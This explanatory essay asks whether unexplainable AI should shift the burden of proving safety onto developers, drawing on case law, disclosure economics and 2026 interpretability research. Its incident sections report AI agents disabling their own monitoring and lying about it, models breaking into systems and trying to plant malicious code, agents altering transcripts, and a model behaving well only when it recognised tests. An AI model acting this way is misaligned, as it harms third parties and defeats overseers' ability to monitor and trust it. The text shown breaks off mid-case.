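# Should inability to explain an AI system shift the burden of proving safety onto its developer?

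## What it means to carry the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses a dispute when the evidence does not settle it. Courts need such a rule because they must give judgment even when nobody can establish what happened, and regulators need one because they must approve or refuse products whose dangers are still uncertain. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they often cannot explain why a system did one thing and not another. If such a system injures somebody, both the injured person and the developer may be unable to show whether anything was wrong with it. The same problem can arise before release, when nobody can prove the system safe or unsafe.

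Under one proposal, a developer that cannot explain its system's behaviour would have to prove the system safe or face the consequences of failing to. Supporters think it fair that whoever built the system should bear the risk of not understanding it. Opponents reply that the rule would keep useful systems from people who need them, and that developers would respond with explanations that merely sound good. Judging the proposal requires knowing exactly what would shift, because "burden of proof" has more than one meaning.

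### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute about special education, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) distinguished two burdens that lawyers had long treated as one. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a court to consider an issue. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker is still undecided at the end.

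The history of the case shows that the burden of persuasion alone can decide the outcome. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district had drawn up an inadequate plan for their son, who had learning disabilities, and they asked the district to pay for a private school. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then placed the burden on the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the ones asking for something.

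The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how probable a claim must be before it counts as proved. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. In the lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, defends the civil standard on grounds of equality. Leggatt argues that refusing a claimant money they are owed is as unjust as taking money from a defendant who doesn't owe it, so the two sides should bear the risk of error equally.

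Leggatt argues that courts need a burden of proof for cases where the evidence is too thin to support any finding. The textbook reason is that somebody has to lose a tie, but he doubts that exact ties ever occur, since nobody can weigh evidence so finely. In his example, a blue bus runs down a pedestrian, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. Two thirds of his audience thought this was enough for the claim to succeed. Leggatt disagrees. He accepts that the figure makes it probable that the bus was the defendant's, but thinks too much is missing, such as which company's buses use that street, for a court to base a finding on it.

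The leading English example is *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). In August 1978 the *Popi M*, an old and badly worn ship carrying sugar, was crossing a calm Mediterranean when water burst through her side into the engine room, and she sank in deep water. Her owners claimed on their insurance and suggested that a submarine had hit her. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge found the submarine very improbable but the insurers' theory close to impossible, so he accepted the owners' explanation. The House of Lords reversed his decision. It held that a judge may always conclude that the cause remains in doubt, in which case the party with the burden of persuasion loses. Here that party was the owners, and the court added that the insurers did not have to prove any cause of their own.

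A party without the burden of proof can win without explaining anything, which matters a good deal for AI. Doubt doesn't produce a compromise either. Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law works with only two values, 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

### Presumptions and rebuttal

Courts and legislatures usually use a presumption rather than shift a burden outright. A presumption is a conclusion that a court must draw once one side has shown certain other facts. It is rebuttable if the other side can defeat it with evidence.

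In 1863 a barrel of flour fell from a window of a dealer's shop in Liverpool and knocked down a passer-by, Mr Byrne, who did not know why it had fallen. *Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Kahn and Lopatka, 2020) traces the Latin phrase in its title to his lawsuit. The phrase refers to the idea that an accident can itself be evidence of carelessness. In most American states, jurors may infer carelessness from such an accident but are not required to.

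A presumption of carelessness would go further, and how far depends on which burden it moves. The Federal Rules of Evidence, in *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, require the party facing a presumption only to produce evidence against it. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, if the dealer offers no evidence, the court must treat his carelessness as proved. If he offers enough for reasonable people to conclude that he was careful (a sound rope, say, and a trained porter), Byrne still has the burden of persuasion. The North Dakota Courts follow a stronger rule, which would require the dealer to prove that he was not careless.

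| Rule | The dealer offers no evidence | The dealer offers some evidence and the jury stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to infer carelessness | The jury may find either way | Byrne loses |
| Presumption that moves production only | The dealer loses | Byrne loses |
| Presumption that moves persuasion | The dealer loses | The dealer loses |

The burden of persuasion matters most when nobody can explain an AI system. Both sides may tell the court everything they know and still leave it undecided, and then only a rule that shifts this burden changes the result.

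### After a harm and before a release

In a claim after harm, the injured person normally has to prove the case. The UK Supreme Court considered one of the old exceptions in *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* (2018), a case about damaged cargo. *The Onus of Proof in Cargo Claims* (Hetherington, 2019) quotes the principle that someone who held another person's goods when they came to harm need not show exactly how it happened, but must show either that he took reasonable care or that any lack of care did not cause the loss. The law can therefore shift the burden of persuasion without requiring an explanation, so a carrier that doesn't know what spoiled the cargo can still win by proving it took reasonable care.

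*The Perennial Question* (McKersey, 2019) reports a remark by Lord Sumption, who gave the judgment in that case, that the burden of proof very rarely decides a case by itself, because trial judges can usually find some evidence that tips the balance. The US Supreme Court likewise expected evenly balanced evidence in few school disputes. The burden may matter more often in disputes over unexplained AI behaviour, because the missing evidence is often what is in dispute.

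When a developer needs permission before release, the developer is the one asking for something, so the ordinary rule already puts the burden of proof on it. In American nuclear licensing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* puts the burden on the applicant unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. For one kind of proceeding, however, the NRC's *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010) gave the applicant the "risk of non-persuasion" but also required whoever wanted a full hearing to show first that there should be one.

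Who carries the burden therefore depends largely on whether the law requires approval before sale. A drug maker must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a medicine. For dietary supplements, the Congressional Research Service explains, the agency acts only after something goes wrong with a product on the market, and the government must then prove its case. A capsule of uncertain safety may therefore be sold if it is legally a supplement, but not if it is legally a drug.

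Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no settled place between these two. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* for the approach used for drugs, in which developers of high-risk systems would have to present evidence that they keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. American law had not gone that far by the summer of 2026, when *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, found no law or current proposal requiring that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks. OpenAI's plan for federal legislation includes a mandatory evaluation by a government body before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology, in its markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a model and that the developer could release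 it if the evaluator missed the deadline, so doubt at the deadline would favour the developer. Anthropic's draft bill would allow blocking above a stated level of threatened damage, deaths or injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Lawmakers would still have to decide who must show whether a model meets such a threshold.

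Government practice has meanwhile moved faster than legislation. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), reports that a presidential order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access, and OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank, a critic of the administration, mainly objects to any president having sole control over the release of such models, and it wants Congress to set the rules. The administration also did not publish its framework for such models, so outsiders cannot tell who had to persuade whom, or of what.

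Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulation. Some commentators would instead rely on lawsuits after harm, without rules before release. A licensing body can prevent an injury that a court could compensate only afterward, though it will sometimes refuse a system that would have injured nobody.

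### An invented case

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule medication. The agent reads prescriptions and test results, sets the time and size of each dose, and sends the order to a bedside pump. One night it orders ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner, and the patient suffers a lasting injury. The developer hands over complete logs, which show the correct prescription going in and the wrong dose coming out. Its engineers rerun the agent on the same inputs thousands of times and get the right dose every time. Neither they nor outside experts can explain the error.

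The patient sues the developer, claiming that the agent was defective, which in product liability law means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Some lawyers will think a tenfold overdose is proof enough, but suppose the court hears all the evidence and remains undecided. Under the ordinary rule the patient then loses, as the owners of the *Popi M* did. If a presumption of defect moved only the burden of production, she would still lose, provided that the developer's test records were good enough to meet it. If the presumption moved the burden of persuasion, she would win.

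A hospital review board might have assessed the same agent a year earlier, before anyone had come to harm. The tests looked good, but the developer could not say how the agent arrived at its doses. If the developer had to persuade the board that the agent was safe, a board left in doubt would keep it out of the wards, whereas if the board had to find a danger before it could refuse, it would have to let the agent in despite the same doubt.

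### The argument for shifting the burden

Those who would put the burden on the developer in such cases rely on three premises:

1. The developer has the best access to the evidence about its system.
2. A system that nobody can explain cannot be assumed safe.
3. Wrongly allowing a dangerous system costs more than wrongly blocking a safe one.
4. So the developer should carry the burden of proving safety.

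Each premise can fail separately, and a case that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

Access is the most familiar of the three. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, complains that injured people cannot prove negligence or defect while only a few laboratories can see the relevant choices about design and training. It proposes strict liability, which goes further than shifting the burden because the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Courts know the principle but apply it sparingly. When Brian Schaffer's parents argued that the school district held the knowledge, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that they had a right to see its records and to obtain an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the district's own. Where disclosure closes the gap in access, premise 1 is much weaker.

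Disclosure costs money, however, and *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) offers a way to account for that cost when assigning the burden of production. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant was at fault, *C* the claimant's cost of proving fault, and *D* the defendant's cost of disproving it. A party with the burden will present the evidence only when it is favourable, so the expected cost is *p* × *C* if the claimant has the burden and (1 − *p*) × *D* if the defendant has it. The court should assign the burden to the party with the lower expected cost. Suppose proof costs a patient $100,000 and a developer $10,000. If developers are at fault in 20% of such cases, the expected cost is $20,000 for the patient and $8,000 for the developer, so the developer should have the burden. If they are at fault in only 5%, the expected costs are $5,000 and $9,500, so the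 patient should have the burden even though proof costs the patient ten times as much.

The model also assumes that evidence exists which would settle the matter, and that both parties know what it contains. In the medication case, no amount of spending would produce such evidence. The developer has the best access to the training data, the test results and the record of its own precautions, and premise 1 is a good reason to make it produce them. But the developer knows no more than the patient does about why the agent ordered that dose.

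Premise 2 fails if something other than an explanation gives good grounds for confidence, as a long record of tests and use might. It also depends on the kind of inability, since a fault that engineers have yet to trace differs from one that no known method could trace. The premise also supports less than it seems to, because we can refuse to assume that a system is safe without assuming that it is dangerous. The judges in the *Popi M* case, for example, declined to assume either cause of the sinking.

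Premise 3 plainly holds for some systems but is doubtful for others. If the medication agent makes fewer mistakes than tired staff do, for example, keeping it out of use also injures patients. The premise fits decisions made before release better than it fits court cases, because civil courts ordinarily treat the two errors as equally serious when deciding claims for money.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not settle which burden should move or what standard the developer should have to meet. *Reframing the burden of proof*, an online post, argues that AI companies should prove their models safe. One commenter at first took "prove" to mean prove conclusively, and would have preferred "burden of evidence". Another thought the demand amounted to a ban on AI development, since nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. That follows only if the standard is near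 certainty. Systems could meet a lower standard, but the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", would be an odd choice for a licence, because few hospitals would want a medication agent that met only that standard of safety.

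## What it means to be unable to explain an AI system

The developer of the medication agent handed over complete logs but still could not explain the overdose. This can happen because a neural network can be easy to record and very hard to understand. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training adjusts these weights, millions or billions at a time, until the network does its task well. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that engineers know the network's arithmetic exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

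An engineer could save every number that a model computes while answering a question. The record might show that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 put out a certain value, but not what that value did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, worked out what this neuron does in one freely downloadable model. It pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, didn't mention John at all. The researchers had to look at what neurons contribute to the model's output and test their guesses by switching neurons off, work that a longer record would not have replaced.

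### Mechanism, reasons, cause and forecast

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want any of four things.

| What they want | The question behind it | What an answer might look like for the medication agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Which computations inside the model produce this behaviour? | Neurons that track the decimal point in a dose fail after certain drug names |
| The reasons for one output | What in the input made the difference? | Without one old test result in the file, the agent orders the right dose |
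| The cause of an incident | Which events led to the harm, including what people did? | A software update had switched off the pump's upper dose limit |
| A reliable forecast | How will the system behave, and how often will it fail? | The agent gets about one order in 200,000 wrong |

An account of the mechanism is usually called a mechanistic explanation. People who ask for an explanation often want a forecast, though a forecast is not strictly an explanation. A hospital board, for example, wants to know why an AI agent failed mainly to know whether it will fail again.

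A developer can have one of these without the others. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one cause, a configuration error in an outside company's test environment that let the models reach the internet. A court deciding who had been careless might need little more than that. But the error does not explain why the models, once online, entered systems without authorisation. Anthropic attributes this to two faults in the models, a readiness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a convenient conclusion. It treats how such faults arise as a separate question, on which it has only early research.

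Forecasts can go wrong when nobody knows the reasons behind the test results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his Google DeepMind team's work, Nanda describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases, but the model was recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then stopped treating the tests as tests, and the researchers could go back to measuring its conduct. They had found one reason for the good results and a way to remove it without needing a general account of the mechanism.

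Conversely, Shone and Dunlap know a good deal about the mechanism of their "John" neuron, but nobody can tell from this how often the model gets facts about the Gospels wrong.

### Two incidents from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents were doing ordinary software work. They considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place.

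OpenAI therefore knows what happened and which instructions the agents misread, and it has some record of their deliberations, but it says it still has no "satisfying explanation". It suggests that the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, which seems to mean that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly and were not trying to escape oversight. If so, the phrase describes the behaviour but doesn't identify what in the model or its training produces it, or when to expect it again. The false denial also shows that a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact, may be unreliable when it comes from the system itself.

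The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with live internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

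During the incident the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation was that it attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, and would have stopped had it known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in a simulated environment. Models on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier work, so the investigators could edit the summary and let the model continue. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification.

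Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications in place. But once the investigators had added about four, the model more often than not answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This rules out a simple lack of information about the target as the cause. It also shows that the behaviour depended far more on an explicit prohibition than on the facts, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaged in motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that allowed the task to continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training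 rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was poor. But they describe their evidence for this as indirect, because they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. They also had to rely heavily on the model's own written reasoning and answers, which nobody knows how to verify.

Their results are also of limited use for predicting behavior. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while a later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much quicker to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and the investigators could not say how much of the improvement was due to that.

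### Refusal, lost records, neglect and ignorance

A developer that says it "cannot explain" its system could be describing any of four conditions, and the medication case can easily be altered to fit each one.

Suppose first that the developer's engineers had traced the overdose to a flaw in the training data, and that the company's lawyers told them to keep quiet. The developer can explain the overdose but refuses to, perhaps for a respectable reason such as protecting a trade secret. A court could order it to disclose what its engineers found.

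The developer might instead delete its logs after thirty days, or never record which version of the model was running on the ward. It may then be sincere when it says that it doesn't know. An order for disclosure won't help because the necessary records don't exist, though an explanation may once have been possible.

An error may also go unexplained because nobody studies the logs that survive. For example, the developer reruns the agent a few times, sees the right dose, and closes the file without investigating. This can be fixed for as long as the evidence lasts, and the developer can usually fix it more easily than anyone else.

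Finally, the developer may still have no answer after keeping full records, investigating thoroughly, and sharing what it had with competent outsiders. This is the only case in which it is fair to say that nobody could know with present methods.

Real cases can mix these conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing, some of which the agents had altered in small ways. He searched METR's report and OpenAI's own for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them. From this he concludes that nobody had read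 the model's internal workings, and that the model therefore only looked unreadable.

Henry's conclusion is fair, although a word search cannot show what investigators tried and left out of their reports. He also presents evidence on the other side, quoting Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who found that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches, as these agents did. METR could not question the main model afterwards because OpenAI said it was no longer available, even to its own researchers. Neglect, loss of access and the limits of the science all played some part, but it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

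The claim that nobody could know is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a negative claim about a whole field. A developer's failure to find an answer is weak support for it, especially if the developer did not try hard. At a minimum, one would want to know which methods the developer used, what it found, and whether people with no stake in the result had the access to repeat the work.

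#### The medication case

As first described, the medication case seems to be one that nobody could explain with present methods, but the description leaves two things open.

The "complete" logs showed the prescription going in and the dose coming out, but they may not have included the model's internal activity on the night of the overdose. Since every rerun produced the right dose, something must have differed that night, perhaps a random choice of the kind many models make when composing an answer, or a detail of the computer system that nobody recorded. An engineer with tools for reading the model's internal activity could therefore examine only runs that lacked the fault. If the developer could have saved enough to reproduce the faulty run exactly, and chose not to, then its inability to explain the overdose is partly a result of that choice.

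The other is what the investigation consisted of. Reruns produce behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system does rather than from its inner workings. They are a sensible start, though a few thousand correct doses can't rule out an error that happens once in a hundred thousand orders. If nobody looked inside the model, the developer can't yet claim that nobody could know the cause, only that its reruns found nothing.

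So the case fits the last condition only if the developer kept what it reasonably could have and its experts examined the model's internals as well as its outputs. Lawyers who call such an error inexplicable would have to prove both.

#### A deployer without the developer's evidence

The hospital, as the agent's deployer, cannot explain the overdose either, but its position is different. Even if it has preserved every record it had, from the pump's settings to the nurses' notes, and questioned everyone on the ward, it has no access to the training data, the developer's test results or the inside of the model. It therefore cannot tell whether the developer knows the cause and is withholding it or doesn't know.

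AISI was in a similar position with Mythos 5, though it was far better equipped than any hospital. It could read the model's full reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic, but it lacked the training details that might have confirmed or ruled out its main hypothesis.

A deployer's inability to explain a system is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists. The hospital may be unable to explain what the agent did because the developer knows and refuses to tell it, or because nobody could know, in which case the developer can't explain it either. The developer can also depend on the hospital for information. The hospital holds the pump records, and if it threw them away, the developer may be unable to discover that the pump, not the agent, multiplied the dose by ten.

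### Interpretability in late 2026

What is impossible to know about an AI system depends on the tools available at the time. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has changed a good deal during 2026, and the developments support two different conclusions.

The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda described how his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure progress. He says that a rigorous investigation of why a model did something need not use the model's mechanisms or even look at its internals. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing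 how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. But Lindsey also describes a growing need for partial accounts. Investigators of incidents like those above want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They usually find out by reading the reasoning the model writes down as it works, but this method is becoming less dependable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

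Over the same months, other researchers have argued that the parts of a network are much easier to understand than almost everyone had believed. Single neurons had seemed hopeless to study because each one responds to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers inferred that networks with too few neurons store several concepts in each one, and they trained additional models to separate those concepts. In one such study in 2023, researchers graded neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0.

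In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now rejects. He now holds that the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. He and his colleagues examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these signals have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2–4% that they do not yet understand. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis, and he warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

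Other work supports at least part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computations about as compactly with neurons as with the features they had been extracting with additional models. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron fits this finding, because it serves two unrelated subjects but contributes the same word each time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concluded that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

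The sceptics mostly doubt that this comes close to explaining a whole model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because knowing what a part does is much less than knowing how the parts combine. Even on Cammarata's numbers, a model with a million neurons would have between 40,000 and 80,000 signals that nobody understands, and any of them might be involved in an error.

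Larger models are harder to explain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions nearly the same. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so explaining a single word from the larger model would mean accounting for far more parts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability research set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour, and objects that nobody knows whether the Goodfire techniques apply to the laboratories' own models, whose designs are not public.

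People now trust interpretability tools to help with searching and auditing, which is the more practical matter for a court or regulator. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than purpose-trained classifiers, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it, which testing the model's answers alone might have missed. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nobody has a method that could certify a large model as free of hidden faults.

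A developer investigating the medication agent in December 2026 would thus have several ways to look inside it, though none guarantees an answer. If the developer tried none of them, its claim that nobody could have explained the error would be hard to believe. The claim would be credible if the developer tried them all and found nothing, but only for that date. Many researchers in 2023, for example, would have insisted that single neurons were unreadable.

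## Adverse inference: what missing evidence allows a court to conclude

When a developer says nobody can explain the overdose, a court often can't tell whether the developer is being honest or hiding what it knows. Courts have long responded to missing evidence with adverse inference, which means they may draw a conclusion against a party based on its failure to produce or keep evidence. If they could do this to every developer that offers no explanation, a new rule on the burden of proof would add little.

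### From a stolen jewel to deleted data

In *Armory v Delamirie* (King's Bench, 1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The boy refused the goldsmith's offer of three halfpence and asked for the jewel back, but got only the empty socket. When he sued, nobody could say what the stones were worth. The court told the jury that, unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, it should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best stones.

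The goldsmith had held the stones, knew what they were and could have brought them to court. The boy had also proved everything except their value, so the court used the inference only to set that. The size of the socket limited how high the value could go, because jewellers could say what the finest stone of that size would fetch.

Lawyers call the destruction of evidence spoliation. The term also covers a failure to preserve evidence for someone else's use in a lawsuit that is pending or reasonably foreseeable, as *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains. Since December 2015, American federal courts have dealt with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists what a court must find before it can do anything:

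1. The party should have preserved the information because of a lawsuit. This duty begins when the party reasonably anticipates one, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2021).
2. The party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

Control matters too, because a party can lose only what it held or had the power to obtain. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may do only what is needed to repair the harm. To draw an adverse inference, the court must also find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case in the opponent's favour, as the law firm Skadden (2018) explains.

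Before 2015, several federal appeals courts had allowed the inference for mere negligence. The drafting committee explained the change in an official note, quoted by the legal software company Logikcull, which says that even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference". Unlike people who destroy evidence on purpose, careless people don't choose what they lose, so the missing evidence could have helped or hurt them. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had hurt the plaintiff, but did not find intent, so the severe measures were unavailable. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, notes that the new rule left the law on physical evidence unchanged.

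Even with intent, the presumption concerns only the lost information. A jury may then conclude that the product was defective, but the claimant still has the burden of persuasion on that point.

### What silence reveals

Economists have worked out when it is reasonable to assume the worst of someone who stays silent. Suppose medication agents range in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each developer can prove its agent's quality at no cost but cannot fake the proof. Hospitals value a silent developer's agent at the average quality of all silent developers' agents.

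If every developer has evidence, all but the worst will disclose it. If all of them stayed silent, hospitals would value each agent at 1/2, so every developer above 1/2 would disclose. The average among the rest would then be 1/4, so those above 1/4 would disclose too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this result, known as unravelling, to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. It also describes the exception that Dye found in 1985. Unravelling fails if some people have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, because those with bad news can then pretend to have none.

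To see by how much, let *q* be the share of developers that truly have no evidence, whatever the quality of their agents, and let *v* be the value that hospitals put on a silent developer's agent. A developer with evidence discloses if its quality is above *v* and stays silent otherwise. The silent developers therefore fall into two groups:

- a share *q* with no evidence, whose average quality is 1/2;
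- a share (1 − *q*)*v* hiding bad news, whose average quality is *v*/2.

Hospitals expect this, so *v* must equal the average over both groups:

*v* = [*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*v* × *v*/2] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*v*² + 2*qv* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is *v* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*). The silent developers are a fraction √*q* of all developers, so the fraction of silent developers who are honest is *q*/√*q* = √*q*.

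| Developers with no evidence (*q*) | Value of a silent developer's agent | Silent developers that truly have no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 90% |

When a quarter of developers have no evidence, half of the silent ones are hiding evidence. Hospitals then value every silent developer's agent at 1/3, but no single value is right for both groups, because agents average 1/2 among developers with no evidence and 1/6 among those hiding it.

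How much a court can infer thus depends on *q*, which varies with the kind of evidence. Almost any developer selling to hospitals has test results and a record of complaints, so *q* is close to 0 for these, and a developer that produces neither deserves suspicion. Very few developers could give a mechanistic explanation of a single wrong dose, so *q* is close to 1 for such an explanation, and a court can infer almost nothing from its absence.

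The model leaves out several things that matter in court. Disclosure may hurt a developer, for instance by exposing a trade secret. If every developer has evidence but loses 0.1 by disclosing it, the same reasoning shows that those with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and hospitals value their agents at 0.1. Developers without evidence may also have worse agents, since careless developers test less, and silence would then indicate lower quality than the table shows. It is also unclear whether harsher penalties bring out more evidence. Dye argued in 2017 that higher damages for staying silent could reduce disclosure, but *Damages and Materiality* (2024) presents a model in which they can encourage firms to be candid.

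### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. When he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

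After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally compiles a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected and did. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued, and from May 2023 they asked for the crash data and the video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts that Tesla said it had searched its servers and the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers, which the police had kept. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it after the crash to Tesla, which had held it ever since.

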